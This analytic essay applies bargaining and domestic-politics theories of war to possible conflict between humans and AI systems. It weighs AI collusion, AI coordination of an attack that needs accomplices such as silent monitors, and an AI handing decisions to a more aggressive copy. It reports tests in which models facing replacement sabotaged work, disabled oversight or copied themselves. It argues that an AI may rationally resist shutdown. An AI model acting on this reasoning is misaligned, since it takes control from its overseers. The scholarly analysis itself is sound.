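In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to conflict between humans and AI systems. He leaves out causes of war that arise from competition among special interests within a state, citing Snyder's book as an example. His reasons are that these causes have less to do with the party under attack and that nobody can say much about the motives of future leaders or interest groups.

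Goldstein can reasonably leave out lobbies because his main purpose is to show that war could break out even if both sides pursued their interests rationally. He argues that the two sides would find it hard to agree on their chances of winning, and that humans could not rely on a bargain with a party whose power was growing quickly.

The omission matters more when Goldstein turns to preventing war. He cites the commercial peace to recommend more trade between humans and AIs, supported by property and contract rights. But much of the evidence for the commercial peace comes from states with active business groups. Goldstein's model does not need such groups, so he can still rely on opportunity cost alone. The record of trading states then gives his recommendation less support, because exporters may have been responsible for some of the peace in that record.

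Goldstein also says his analysis applies to many kinds of AI party, including a single superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical agents, and a union, corporation or government of AIs that differ from each other. He thinks the structure of the agents matters less than the structure of the game they play. The constituency argument implies the opposite, since a single agent would have no business groups and identical agents would probably have none, but a government of different AIs might have several.

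In his account of how an AI government could develop, AIs might begin by going on strike at the companies that use them, then pool resources for research, and later pay taxes for police forces that protect them from hostile humans and other AIs. Such a government could include AIs that made their living by trading with people. It would also have police forces and research programmes that wanted more resources, much like the bureaucracies in Snyder's theory. AI blocs might therefore take the place of business groups, but they would not necessarily favour peace.

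### The human side keeps its lobbies

Humans would still have business groups with a stake in AI. If a government shut down advanced AI systems or kept them under very tight control, developers would lose their products, investors would lose their capital, and customers would lose services they depended on. These losses would be large and fall on relatively few firms, while everyone would share the risk of leaving a dangerous system running. Developers would not need to lobby if the government already feared losing their investment.

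California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down completely. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. His stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by the risks of how people used them, so the veto does not prove that the companies' pressure was decisive. But the letter shows that people who earn their living from an industry can press for stricter limits on it.

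The companies were defending their business, and that interest would not always lead them to keep peace with AI systems. A developer might fight a shutdown law and still delete a misaligned system in order to sell a better one. To the deleted system, the developer would be the attacker. If AIs gained the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, developers would own less of what the systems produced and would have less reason to defend them, though customers would still want to keep trading.

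Some human groups might press for conflict. Workers who lose their jobs to AI resemble an industry that suffers from imports, and Kellogg's argument suggests they would ask for protection instead of war. But protection and war are harder to tell apart here than they are between states. A tariff on foreign steel does not threaten the foreign government's survival, while a law that removed AI systems from most jobs could lead companies to shut many of them down, which Salib and Goldstein count as an attack. Although he sets interest groups aside, Goldstein warns that human leaders might make AIs a scapegoat for economic problems and start a war as a diversion. He compares this to the argument that Argentina's rulers fought over the Falklands in 1982 to distract from trouble at home.

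### A bargain in which only one side is restrained

Kellogg expects trade to reduce military conflict between two states only if business is powerful in both, and otherwise to have no effect. If humans traded with a unitary AI system, only the human side would have business groups, so on her theory trade would do nothing to prevent war between them.

In the bargaining model, trade can still make a deal possible when only one side takes its loss into account, if that side has enough to lose. The two overconfident rivals in the earlier example, who each expected 56 from a fight over 100, could reach a deal once each also had 10 in trade to lose. Suppose instead that only the human side takes the lost trade into account, perhaps because the AI system no longer needs anything that people sell. Humans would accept 46, but the AI system would still want 56. Together that is 102, more than the 100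 available, so no deal is possible, as Kellogg predicts. But if humans stood to lose 15, they would accept 41. The total would then be 97, and a deal would be possible, though the AI system would get at least 56 of the 100.

One-sided restraint can therefore keep the peace if it is strong enough, but the restrained side may have to accept a worse settlement. This is also true when both sides agree about their strength. If each side expects 40 from war, and only humans would also lose trade worth 10, humans would accept anything above 30, and the AI system could hold out for up to 70 instead of 60. Strong business lobbies could lead humans to accept even less by persuading a government to treat the loss as greater than it is.

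The AI system would not necessarily get the better terms. *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (2009) uses bargaining theory to show that the less dependent trading partner does not automatically gain political influence over the other. It gains influence only if both sides do better by exchanging economic benefits for political concessions than by bargaining over the economic gains alone. For example, an AI system that already charged humans as much as they would pay would have to lower its prices to get political concessions in return for continuing to trade. Russett and Oneal's finding that lopsided trade does not raise the risk of conflict is also mildly reassuring, although they measured dependence on trade, not the influence of business.

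The effects over time are harder to judge. Papayoanou concludes in *Power Ties* that close economic ties can make war more likely, because a hostile state may attack if it sees that business interests have kept its rival from mounting a credible defence. AI companies could similarly weaken humans by blocking precautions while these were still easy to take. Goldstein points out that any bargain over an off-switch is also a bargain over power, since whoever controls the switch is stronger in the next dispute. If business pressure led humans to give up such controls, they would negotiate from a weaker position later.

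But humans also have more reason to attack early, because they are losing ground. Goldstein adds that AIs may strike first because they expect a human attack, so business groups that made a human attack less likely would reduce both dangers. He also notes that a rising power in a productive trading relationship may have less reason to demand new terms. One-sided restraint is therefore most useful while humans are the stronger side and most likely to start a war. Once the AI side is stronger, human business groups can still hold back their own governments, but they have no such influence over the AIs, which are then more dangerous.

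## Leaders who answer to voters, and whether an AI system answers to anyone

A country's losses can influence the leaders who decide on war through lobbying, and also through those leaders' fear of losing office. Kant wrote that for a ruler who loses nothing in a war, going to war is "the easiest thing in the world to do". He expected republics to be more careful, because the people who suffer from a war have a say in who governs them. Schultz (1999), in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?*, traces much modern work on accountability to this idea. Leaders who suffer nothing personally from a war can still lose office over it. If a war closes export markets, for example, the workers who lose their jobs can vote against the government that started the war.

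Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors ask how many supporters a leader must keep satisfied. In their selectorate theory, the selectorate is the group of people who have some say in choosing the leader. A dictator may need only a few hundred generals and officials and can reward them with jobs and contracts. An elected leader may need millions of people, too many to reward individually, and so depends on policies that benefit everyone.

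Suppose a dictator and an elected leader each have $1 billion to hand out to their backers, and losing a war would cost every citizen $2,000. If the dictator has 500 backers, they get $2 million each, far more than they would lose in the war. If the elected leader has 10 million, they get $100 each, which makes up for little of the loss. *Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) summarises the theory that a large coalition is more expensive to keep satisfied, so losing a war is worse for democratic leaders, who are generally less willing to fight as a result.

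### Threats that an audience makes believable

Accountability may also change what a rival believes. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, a penalty that people at home impose for retreating from a public confrontation, and this penalty grows as the confrontation continues. Bluffing is therefore risky for an accountable leader, which makes such a leader's threats more believable and helps each side learn whether the other would really fight.

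If accountability mainly gives leaders more to lose from war, a state threatened by a democracy has some reason to doubt the threat and resist. If accountability mainly makes threats credible, the state should be more inclined to give way. Schultz tested these opposing predictions on disputes from 1816 to 1980. States were less likely to respond with military action when the challenger was a democracy, and the difference was about as large as that between a minor and a major power. This could be because democracies picked opponents who were unlikely to resist, but Schultz tentatively rejected that explanation after a partial check.

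It is less clear why voters would punish a bluff, since bluffing is sometimes the best policy. Schultz admits that nobody has fully explained this. Gartzke and Lupu are also ambivalent about audience costs, though other scholars' case studies against the theory did not convince them.

Audience costs do not always make a country more peaceful. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) fits a model to monthly records of disputes from 1993 to 2007. In most cases, raising a country's audience costs in the model made it start more disputes, because its opponents were more likely to concede, but also discouraged those opponents from starting disputes. Raising the costs for both countries in a pair made peace more likely in 80 per cent of pairs.

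A single AI system has no domestic audience, so nobody on its own side would punish it for threatening to stop running a power grid and then giving way. It also has no opposition party to contradict it publicly, which Schultz thinks makes bluffing harder for a government. Humans might learn about the system's intentions by inspecting its records, much as foreign governments learn from a free press, but only if the system could not falsify the records. Even if audience costs existed, they would reveal only how willing a party was to fight. Baliga and Sjöström consider uncertainty about each side's strength the harder obstacle to a peaceful bargain.

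### Putting a number on the gap between leader and country

Jackson and Morelli's model measures how far a leader's interest in war differs from the country's. Countries i and j have wealth wᵢ and wⱼ. A war costs each country a fraction C of its wealth, and the winner also takes a fraction G of the loser's wealth. Country j wins with probability pⱼᵢ. The decision-maker in country j, who might be a monarch or the median voter, controls a fraction aⱼ of the country's wealth and would get a fraction a′ⱼ of anything it won. The ratio between these fractions is the decision-maker's political bias:

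Bⱼ = a′ⱼ / aⱼ

Country j's decision-maker wants war if

Bⱼ pⱼᵢ G wᵢ > [C + (1 − pⱼᵢ) G] wⱼ

The left side is the country's expected gain multiplied by the bias, and the right side is its expected loss.

Suppose both countries have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. The winner takes 20 per cent of the loser's wealth, and the war destroys 10 per cent of each side's. Each country has a 50 per cent chance of winning 20, so its expected gain is 10. It is certain to lose 10 and has a 50 per cent chance of losing another 20, so its expected loss is 20. An unbiased decision-maker, whose bias is 1, therefore prefers peace, while one with a bias above 2 prefers war. For example, a king who held 5 per cent of his country's wealth but would take 15 per cent of the spoils would have a bias of 3. He would expect to gain 1.5 and lose 1, so he would prefer war even though his country would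 expect to lose more than it gained.

Leaders can gain things other than money from a war. Jackson and Morelli mention generals who gain power and politicians who find it easier to win an election during a war. Bias can also fall below 1, because a leader who would lose office after a defeat may give the possible losses extra weight.

Their model does not include trade, but it is easy to add. If war would also end trade worth 15 to country j, the expected loss would rise from 20 to 35. A leader who bore the same share of this loss as of the other losses would need a bias above 3.5 to want war, so the king with a bias of 3 would now keep the peace. But if the merchants bore all of the lost trade and had no power over the king, he would still fight. Accountability helps trade prevent war by making the leader share the merchants' loss.

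A biased leader may still accept payment instead of fighting. In the original example, without trade, an unbiased country would pay up to 10, its net expected loss from war, to avoid fighting. A rival leader with a bias of 4 would accept 5. If both leaders are biased, they may not reach a deal. A leader with a bias of 1.5 would pay at most 5, while a rival with a bias of 5 would demand at least 6.

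Jackson and Morelli prove that two unbiased countries never go to war if they can pay each other and the recipient can commit to peace. They suggest that this may explain why democracies rarely fight each other, but they assume that democratic leaders are less biased on average and do not measure the bias of real leaders.

### Why a single AI system might need no voters

The same model suggests a good reply to the worry that nobody can vote an AI system out. A single AI system that made the decision, took all the gains and bore all its own side's losses would have a bias of 1, so it would count those losses without needing an election. In this respect it might be safer than a democracy, where elections only partly align the leader's interests with the public's.

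So the lack of elections is not by itself a reason to expect war. But a bias of 1 does not guarantee peace, because it means only that a party gives equal weight to its gains and losses. Suppose the AI system in the example had a 90 per cent chance of winning. Its expected gain would be 18 and its expected loss 12, so it would attack even without any bias. If it would also lose trade worth 15 by going to war, its expected loss would be 27, and it would not attack. Trade prevents the attack only because the system values what it gets from trade, so a self-sufficient system with no use for anything people sell would still attack.

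An unbiased party may also attack because it has little to lose. If each side has an even chance of winning whatever its wealth, a system with 40 facing humans with 100 would expect to gain 10 and lose 8. With 60, it would still expect to gain 10 but would expect to lose 12, so it would not attack. This supports Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AI systems own property. But property could also make a system stronger, and if the richer side always won, letting a system become richer than humans could make attacking worthwhile.

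Elections may also make leaders more cautious than their country's interests require. A leader who feared losing office might have a bias of 0.5. This leader would refuse to fight the war that offers a 90 per cent chance of victory and no loss of trade, because they would count the gain as 9 and the loss as 12. The unbiased AI system would fight because it lacks this extra caution. It also has no exporters who might block a war that would benefit their country as a whole.

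An AI system might even have reason to create a gap between its own goals and those of whatever decides for it. Jackson and Morelli show that citizens can gain by choosing a leader who is more warlike than they are, because other countries will pay that leader to keep the peace. In the original example, two unbiased sides would not pay each other anything, but if one side appointed a negotiator with a bias of 4, the other would have to pay at least 5 to avoid war. An AI system could try this by handing the decision to a copy with more aggressive goals. The tactic would work only if humans could see what it had done and believed that it could not easily take the decision back. It is also risky, because Jackson and Morelli find that when countries choose their leaders before they know how much a war would be worth, choosing a biased leader can end in war.

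Removing the gap also does not solve the commitment problem. Jackson and Morelli give an example with two unbiased countries, one with wealth of 20 and the other with 25. The richer country is sure to win a war, which would cost each side 10 per cent of its wealth and give the winner 40 per cent of the loser's. The poorer country would pay up to 10 for peace. But that payment would leave it with 10 and its rival with 35. The rival could then attack at a cost of 3.5 and gain 4, so it would take the money and attack anyway.

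Baliga and Sjöström describe a related problem, in which paying a rival can make it a bigger threat. They call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders. They note that a series of short-term deals may avoid war if power grows smoothly with wealth and the rival can at least make short-term commitments. Small contracts with AI systems might work similarly, since neither side would have to hand over much at once. Such contracts would offer less protection if a system could suddenly become much stronger, for example by improving its own design.

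### Why shutdown is not like an election

The nearest counterpart to an election is the developer's power to retrain an AI system or shut it down. The two are somewhat alike, because a system that expects to lose its position if it behaves badly has a reason to behave well. The developer can safely use this power on weak systems, because their resistance would fail, but the moderately powerful systems that concern Salib and Goldstein might resist successfully.

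The main difference is that the people who can remove a state's leader are on the leader's own side. British voters can dismiss a prime minister who starts a ruinous war, and they judge the war by what it did to Britain. A developer can remove an AI system, but it is on the other side of a dispute between humans and the system, and it judges the system by its usefulness to the developer. The equivalent between states would be letting French voters dismiss the British prime minister. This might make the prime minister very considerate towards France, but it would also give Britain a strong reason to end the arrangement, by force if necessary.

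An AI system also loses more by being removed than an elected leader does. A prime minister who loses an election can stand again, and the next government will probably share some of their aims. For an AI system, deletion or retraining may be permanent, and its replacement may work against its goals.

Whether the threat of shutdown restrains an AI system depends on whether the system can avoid shutdown by behaving well. In the original example, a system with wealth of 100 has an even chance of winning a war. If it won, it would have 110 and nobody could shut it down. Suppose that if it lost, humans would shut it down, leaving it with nothing. War would then be worth 55 on average. If humans shut down only systems that attack them, peace is worth 100, so the threat gives the system a strong reason to keep the peace. But if the developer has a 50 per cent chance of replacing the system however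 well it behaves, peace is worth only 50, and the system does better to fight.

In Salib and Goldstein's account, good behaviour does little to protect a partly misaligned AI system, because the company gains by replacing it even if it has done nothing wrong. On this account, the company's power to replace the system is a reason for conflict. Democratic leaders, by contrast, can improve their chances of staying in office by avoiding disastrous wars.

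There is some evidence that AI systems resist replacement. Salib and Goldstein cite two studies from around the end of 2024 in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. Some of the models made deliberate mistakes, tried to disable oversight mechanisms, or tried to copy themselves to other servers. The tests were artificial, so they show that models can behave this way but not how often they would in ordinary use.

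The company's incentives in making its own decision also differ from the public's, a gap that accountability is supposed to close. Suppose a company would get 30 per cent of the benefit of replacing a system but would bear only 1 per cent of the harm if the system retaliated. By analogy with Jackson and Morelli's measure, its bias would be 30, the ratio of the two shares. Voters could make a government regulate such decisions, but they cannot vote out the head of a private company.

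A developer could try to make shutdown more like an election by promising to keep any system that behaved well. But the old system might doubt the promise, just as it might doubt a right not to be deleted. The developer could also technically keep its promise while giving nearly all its computers to a newer system, which Salib and Goldstein compare to starving the old one.

They also point out that a right not to be deleted might bring a strange kind of peace. In their game, AIs obey only because humans are exploiting them and resisting would be worse. If humans became kinder and left AIs free to pursue their own goals, without also giving them the right to trade, AIs would do better to attack.

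An independent body might make more credible decisions about shutting down an AI system than a company that profits from replacing it. The body could require evidence of misconduct, which would give a well-behaved system more reason to expect to survive. But humans would still have the power to remove the system, and they would probably use it to protect human interests. Other AI systems would be a closer counterpart to voters if they would suffer from a war and could remove the system that wanted to start it.

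## The case that many AI systems with different stakes could restrain one another

A war between humans and AI might involve more than one AI system. Several companies are developing advanced AI, and future systems could have different owners, goals and sources of income. Suppose one system designs drugs for hospitals, another manages a pension fund, and a third runs automated mines that supply other AIs. A war with humans would ruin the drug designer and probably the fund manager, while the mine operator might profit from the demand for metal. Gains and losses would fall on different parties, as they do within a state at war. The drug designer, like an exporter, would have a reason to oppose the war. It could refuse to help with an attack, warn people about it, or side with them.

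### Attacks that need accomplices

An AI system planning an attack might need a supply of chips, electricity from a grid that another system manages, and monitoring systems that don't report the intrusion. Any of these systems could stop or delay the attack by refusing to help. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* suggests that classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on assuming that AIs could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, an AI deciding whether to seek power faces much more complex trade-offs. For example, it cannot recruit an accomplice without revealing part of its plan, and a system that depends on people for its income has a reason to report the plan.

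Even AI systems that would all gain from an attack could fail to coordinate one. Goldstein borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a mob of twenty faces a man with six bullets. The mob could overpower him only if its members coordinate. Goldstein suggests that people could make coordination harder for AIs by building them with a wide range of architectures, so that they think in very different ways.

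Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, made a similar argument about collusion, meaning secret cooperation between AI systems against the people who use them. He thinks collusion tends to become harder as the systems differ more in their abilities, knowledge and situations, and as their roles set them against each other, such as when one system has the job of finding a competitor's faults. Adding more systems can make it harder still. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* applies the argument to systems that only answer questions, and concludes that nothing prevents people from using even superintelligent systems of this kind to work on AI safety.

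Drexler's argument depends on the roles people give AI systems rather than on what the systems earn. An AI auditor might expose a plot because its developer trained it to find faults, even if it owned nothing and would lose nothing in a war. The argument is therefore useful now, while AIs have no property. But it relies on people continuing to assign the roles, whereas an economic stake could restrain a system that nobody controlled.

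Critics doubt that the systems would stay in their roles. If people set twenty very capable systems against each other, the systems might notice that they would all do better by cooperating, and the intelligence that makes them good auditors would also help them find a deal. In a later reply, Drexler quotes a different objection, that dividing AI into separate services will either leave out the essential part of intelligence or put enough of it into one service to recreate the whole alignment problem. He answers that this confuses his model of AI services with his argument about collusion, which does not assume any limit on intelligence. The answer is fair, but it does not settle whether the difficulty of colluding would grow faster than AIs' ability to collude. The number of systems also matters, because two systems that debate each other need only one agreement to collude.

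### Property that a war would endanger

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi gives AIs a reason to refuse to help seize human property, even if they have no human customers. If AIs own property under the same laws as humans, an AI that helps with a seizure weakens the rules that protect its own property. Other AIs might seize its property next. Even if they didn't, it might find little to buy, because others would stop working and investing for fear of losing what they had.

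Suppose an AI system owns assets worth 100 and would gain 5 from joining a seizure of human property. If the seizure created a 10 per cent chance that other AIs would later take everything the system owned, it would expect to lose about 10, so it should oppose the seizure. If the chance were only 2 per cent, it would expect to lose about 2, so it should join. Assadi's argument therefore depends on how far AIs would see the treatment of humans as a guide to how they would be treated themselves.

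Assadi thinks they would see it that way. He points out that Alaska's total wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion, and that the other 49 states could change the constitution to take it and easily win a civil war. He thinks they hold back mainly because the seizure would destroy trust in property everywhere. He also cites the Bolsheviks, who nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921, then retreated from the policy after the economy collapsed. Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time, so the policy was not the only cause of the collapse.

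If Assadi is right, some systems that don't sell to people would also have a stake in peace. The mining system has no human customers, but it might keep its savings in a human bank and rely on human courts to enforce its contracts. It could join the drug designer in an AI bloc, a set of AI systems that share an economic stake and would act together on it. This bloc could outlast trade in human labour. Assadi argues that even if people did no useful work and lived on their investments, there would still be a reason not to rob them, because doing so would weaken everyone's property rights.

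The danger is that AIs would settle on a different rule that excluded humans. One possibility is a single superintelligence with no other AIs to worry about, which could emerge if AI research done by AIs sped itself up. In the model Assadi uses, progress accelerates if software efficiency more than doubles with each doubling of total research effort, and otherwise it fizzles out. Assadi thinks recent data make acceleration about 50 per cent likely, though he calls the data extremely noisy. In January 2026 he put the chance of an explosion in AI progress at only 5 to 10 per cent, because chips would be in fixed supply during such a burst and AIs would have to produce all their own data. This lower figure is a personal judgement.

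AIs might become so good at coordinating that they no longer need property rights to settle disputes among themselves. Assadi replies that rational parties fail to agree because they hide information and cannot bind themselves to promises, and that greater intelligence does not remove either obstacle. AIs could show each other their source code, but neural networks are hard to understand even for the systems that run on them. They could jointly build another AI to enforce an agreement, but one of them might secretly give it a flaw to exploit later. These obstacles, which also cause war in the bargaining model, make peace between humans and AIs harder to negotiate, but they also make it harder for AIs to conspire.

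AIs might coordinate imperfectly but still well enough to exclude humans. Assadi objects that Amazon is far better organised than someone selling ice cream on a beach, yet does not rob the seller. But the seller is safe partly because the police and courts are stronger than Amazon, and humans could not count on similar protection in a war with AIs.

The simplest rule would be that AIs have property rights and humans do not, but Assadi asks why the line should fall there, when mixed groups of humans and AIs could just as well compete with each other. He thinks AIs would be most likely to unite against humans if they were enslaved, because they would all have the same grievance. *Consider granting AIs freedom* similarly argues that legal rights would reduce AIs' incentive to deceive and manipulate people and let both sides benefit from trade.

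The historical evidence only partly supports this reply. Assadi notes that the British did not confiscate all property in India, and that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. But he accepts that the United States took much more from Native Americans, and he regards the colonisation of Tasmania as the most plausible case in which taking everything was rational. He argues that the removal of the Cherokees was a costly mistake, because other tribes became less willing to trust American offers and the wars with them grew worse. These costs came from other potential victims. Assadi's argument depends on settlers coming to doubt their own titles to land, which he does not claim happened. Settlers may have concluded that they were safe because a clear line separated them from the tribes, and AIs could conclude the same from a line between AIs and humans.

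Assadi concludes that AIs are more likely to seize human property if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs suddenly encounters humans than if different kinds of AI develop gradually inside organisations that include people. He expects gradual development because AIs' skills are so uneven. A system may solve very hard mathematical problems but struggle to book a flight, so he thinks AIs and people will need each other for some time.

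### A vote on war

AIs with different stakes would need some way to decide together whether to fight. According to Goldstein, they could hold online polls, pool money through digital banks and cryptocurrencies, and use cyberattacks to punish systems that disobeyed. Very large AI corporations that protected the interests of AIs might also grow powerful enough to rival states.

Goldstein answers the objection that AIs have no government, and so could not organise a war, by suggesting that they could make collective decisions. He treats such decisions as a means of fighting humans. But if AIs voted on whether to attack, they might vote against it, and systems that stood to lose from a war would have a chance to object.

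The influence of AIs that live by trade with humans would depend on the voting rule. If they made up 30 per cent of AIs and voted against a war that all the others supported, the war would go ahead under simple majority rule, but a rule requiring three-quarters to agree would block it. Goldstein does not say which rule AIs would adopt. Systems that could copy themselves might also multiply their votes, so the AIs would first have to agree on how to count voters.

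A vote against war would restrain the AIs that wanted war only if the other AIs could enforce it. Goldstein argues that AIs do not need a government to fight, since even poorly coordinated systems could wage a guerrilla war inside existing states. To prevent that, the peaceful majority would need police and money. An AI government with enough police and money to control its most aggressive members might also be strong enough to fight humans, and it could use cyberattacks to force reluctant systems into a war as easily as to keep aggressive ones out.

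### Institutions that could keep AI systems divided

Goldstein proposes giving AIs varied architectures and tying them to existing states, both of which would make it harder for AIs to unite. An AI tied to a human state would have a strong national identity and some political and legal rights there. A French AI might then identify with France more than with AIs elsewhere. Loyalty as well as trade would restrain it, though it might also be more willing to fight for France against another country. Goldstein worries most about weak states, where a successful rebellion by AIs could produce an AI state. He suggests that other countries could commit in advance to intervene against such a rebellion.

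He also proposes a democratic AI state, on the grounds that democracies almost never fight each other. People could either bring AIs into existing democracies or help them build a new one. Separately, he suggests that AIs could have their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that any war might stay within its borders.

These proposals conflict. Varied architectures and national loyalties would make it harder for AIs to act together, while a separate AI state would organise them. Goldstein also recommends designing AIs to reason more like humans, so that both sides make similar estimates of who would win a war, but AIs that all reasoned like humans would also understand each other more easily. Elections in an AI state would make its leaders answer to AI citizens, and would favour peace with humans only if enough of those citizens stood to lose from war. An advantage of making AIs citizens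 of existing democracies is that they would vote alongside humans. In a paper with Salib, however, Goldstein sees little need for AIs to have political rights.

Salib and Goldstein discuss what they call equilibria of power, but they mean a balance between humans and AIs. They want to stop AIs from becoming so powerful that they would lose nothing by going to war. Besides the legal duties they would attach to AI rights, they propose severe penalties based on how far a violation helped an AI towards uncontrollable power, instead of on the harm it had done so far. They also want humans to become stronger. A global off-switch, for example, could help without being reliable, because even a moderate chance that it worked would increase the losses an AI could expect from an attack.

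Some arrangements would give AIs a reason to oppose each other, though none would require them to. Salib and Goldstein suggest that AIs might pay for technologies that made people more useful to them, such as brain-computer interfaces, much as American firms invest in workers and industry abroad. An AI that had made such an investment would lose it in a war. A rule against AIs improving at tasks that people still do better would also preserve trade, and so keep more AIs dependent on human partners.

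Some researchers propose that a second AI should check any code an AI wants to run. In his interview with Filan, Salib suggested that people could use similar methods to enforce laws on AIs with rights, and could pay an AI more if it accepted closer monitoring. Some AIs might then earn their living by monitoring others, which would give them a direct interest in preserving the human institutions that paid them.

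### What the argument requires

For this restraint to work, the systems' stakes must really differ, and systems with different jobs may still want the same thing. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) predicts that AIs will eventually adopt something close to a shared set of aims, after a hard-to-predict period in which people may have enough bargaining power to get some of their values included. The essay also argues that AIs with one aim could still contain competing strategies and views of the world, so visible disagreement among AIs would not prove that any of them stood to lose by a war. Investment could also bring the systems' stakes closer together. If the drug designer put half its savings into the mines, it would have less reason to fear a war.

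The losses must fall on systems that can act. A system that tutors schoolchildren might lose all its income in a war but control nothing an attacker needs. The systems that run chip factories and data centres would have much more power to obstruct an attack, but they might sell mainly to other AIs.

This restraint also depends on an attack needing many participants. A system that could design and release a deadly virus by itself would not need to persuade anyone to help, and one that needed help but could copy itself might not have to ask anyone else.

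Finally, dissenters must be hard to buy off or replace. In the earlier example, where the war's winners gained 12 and exporters lost 10, the winners could pay the exporters 10 and still keep 2. Human exporters rarely receive such an offer and would have little reason to believe it. AIs that could make binding promises to each other might strike this deal easily. If they could not make such promises, an attacker could try to train a substitute for a system that refused, or take over its chips, unless that system controlled and could defend its own hardware.

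## Does trade keep the peace where no one at home can check the leader?

No AI system answers to voters, and a single system may contain nothing like an exporter. This matters less if trade also restrains states whose leaders can ignore both groups, and dictatorships are the closest examples. If trade discourages dictators from fighting about as well as it discourages elected leaders, its effect probably depends little on domestic politics, and the record of trading states supports Salib and Goldstein's proposal. If trade restrains only leaders whom someone at home can punish, that record is a poor guide to AI systems.

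### Dictators in the statistics

Most studies of trade and conflict cannot show whether trade restrains dictators, because they estimate one effect of trade for all states and a separate effect of democracy. Suppose heavy trade cuts the yearly risk of a dispute from 3 per cent to 1 per cent among pairs of democracies but leaves it at 3 per cent among pairs of dictatorships. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the average risk falls from 3 to 2 per cent, so a researcher would report that trade reduces conflict by a third, even after controlling for democracy. To detect the difference, the researcher would have to estimate trade's effect on dictatorships separately.

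Gelpi and Grieco (2008), in *Democracy, Interdependence, and the Sources of the Liberal Peace*, did this for conflicts that states started between 1950 and 1992. They reasoned that elected leaders depend more than dictators on successes such as economic growth to stay in office. Since trade can promote growth, elected leaders should be more reluctant to attack a trading partner. The data supported this, and the result held across different sources of trade and conflict data. Gelpi and Grieco think this result may explain why earlier studies disagreed, and they doubt that trade alone can stop autocracies from using force.

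Ito (2025), in *Trade and War, Revisited*, found a similar pattern in data for 1976 to 2014. He classed countries as democratic, hybrid or authoritarian, and compared each pair of countries with itself over time. For two democracies, doubling trade was associated with a fall of about 0.05 percentage points in the yearly risk of a dispute. That is about a ninth of the average risk in his data, which is 0.44 per cent (1,178 of 267,344 observations contain a dispute). For two authoritarian states, he found no effect distinguishable from zero. When only one of the two was authoritarian, the effect was weak or nearly absent.

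Ito could not show that trade caused the difference. He tried the method that Martin, Mayer and Thoenig had used to isolate the effect of trade, but found impossible values in their data, such as 5 or 8 for a variable that can only be 0, 1 or 2. After he corrected these values, the method no longer worked. He used the previous year's trade instead, but this does not rule out that good relations between two governments both increase trade and reduce fighting. He reproduced Martin, Mayer and Thoenig's result using trade from the same year as a dispute, but not using trade from four years before it.

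Other studies report that trade promotes peace whatever the type of government. *How the Wealth of Nations Conditions the Liberal Peace* (Mousseau, Hegre and Oneal, 2003) examined fatal disputes between 1885 and 1992 and found that trade reduced them independently, while the effect of democracy depended on how rich the countries were. *Causes of Peace*, which covers the same years, also finds that trade has a substantial effect of its own, especially on fatal disputes. These results are compatible with Gelpi and Grieco's, because an effect that is independent of democracy in this sense can still be an average of a large effect on democracies and a small one on dictatorships.

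*Autocracies and the International Sources of Cooperation* (Mazumder, 2017) provides more direct evidence that economic ties can restrain autocracies. It finds that autocracies that become more central in the network of trade agreements are less likely to start a militarised dispute. The agreements would then be a check from outside the country. However, rulers choose whether to sign trade agreements, and a ruler who is planning a war has less reason to sign one.

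Feng and colleagues' research on cheaper air transport avoids this problem, because rulers did not choose how far their countries were from their partners by air. CSIS reports that trade reduced the risk of conflict most in China, South Korea, Thailand, Myanmar and the Philippines. China was a one-party state throughout the period, and the other four were under authoritarian rule for part of it. This seems to contradict Gelpi and Grieco. But if the ranking comes from applying one average effect to each country's own growth in trade, it shows only where trade grew most.

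Kellogg wrote in 2017 that later studies had not replicated Gelpi and Grieco's finding, though Ito's results have since given it some support. Kellogg also objected to treating all autocracies alike, because newer work suggests that some autocrats answer to people at home for their foreign policy. If so, an average across autocracies combines rulers with real constraints and rulers with almost none, and only the second group resembles a party without domestic politics. Trade probably restrains autocracies less than democracies, but it may still have a modest effect on them, which would be hard to detect because disputes are so rare.

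### Taxes, oil and open markets

Businesses may also check a leader, as voters do in elections. Kellogg's own tests concern the influence of business, which she measures roughly by tax revenue, credit to private firms and private investment, each as a share of national income. A government that depends on taxes has to listen to the people who pay them. When President Álvaro Uribe of Colombia wanted a new tax to expand the war against the FARC guerrillas, business leaders insisted on a council through which they could oversee military purchases.

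Her data cover 1960 to 2007 and count disputes in which at least one person died. When she leaves out measures of business influence, her estimates imply that doubling trade lowers the odds of a fatal dispute by about 7 per cent. This reduction grows with tax revenue, from 2 or 3 per cent where taxes are 10 per cent of national income to about 17 per cent where they are 30 per cent. More credit to private firms also strengthens the effect, while private investment makes no clear difference.

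Kellogg also looked at how severe disputes became, on a scale from 2 to 200 that combines the level of force with the number of deaths. Trade had no effect on whether a dispute began, but doubling trade lowered severity by about 2 points. Credit no longer made a significant difference in this test.

She calls her measures very imperfect. Tax figures were available for little more than a quarter of her observations. Rich democracies also tend to collect more tax than poor dictatorships, and her model controls for democracy but does not let the effect of trade vary with it, so tax revenue may partly reflect the influence of voters. The result is evidence that trade does more to keep the peace when a government depends on its citizens for money, but it is weaker evidence that exporters in particular are responsible.

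Oil states provide another test because their governments can pay for much of what they do without taxing anyone. Pairs that included an oil-dependent state were 44 per cent more likely to have a fatal dispute, and Kellogg found that trade did not reduce conflict in these pairs but reduced it substantially in others. Her main example is Venezuela, where businesses could not protect their interests under Hugo Chávez. He mobilised for war against neighbouring Colombia despite the two countries' close economic ties. In Colombia, by contrast, business leaders took part in national security decisions, formally and informally.

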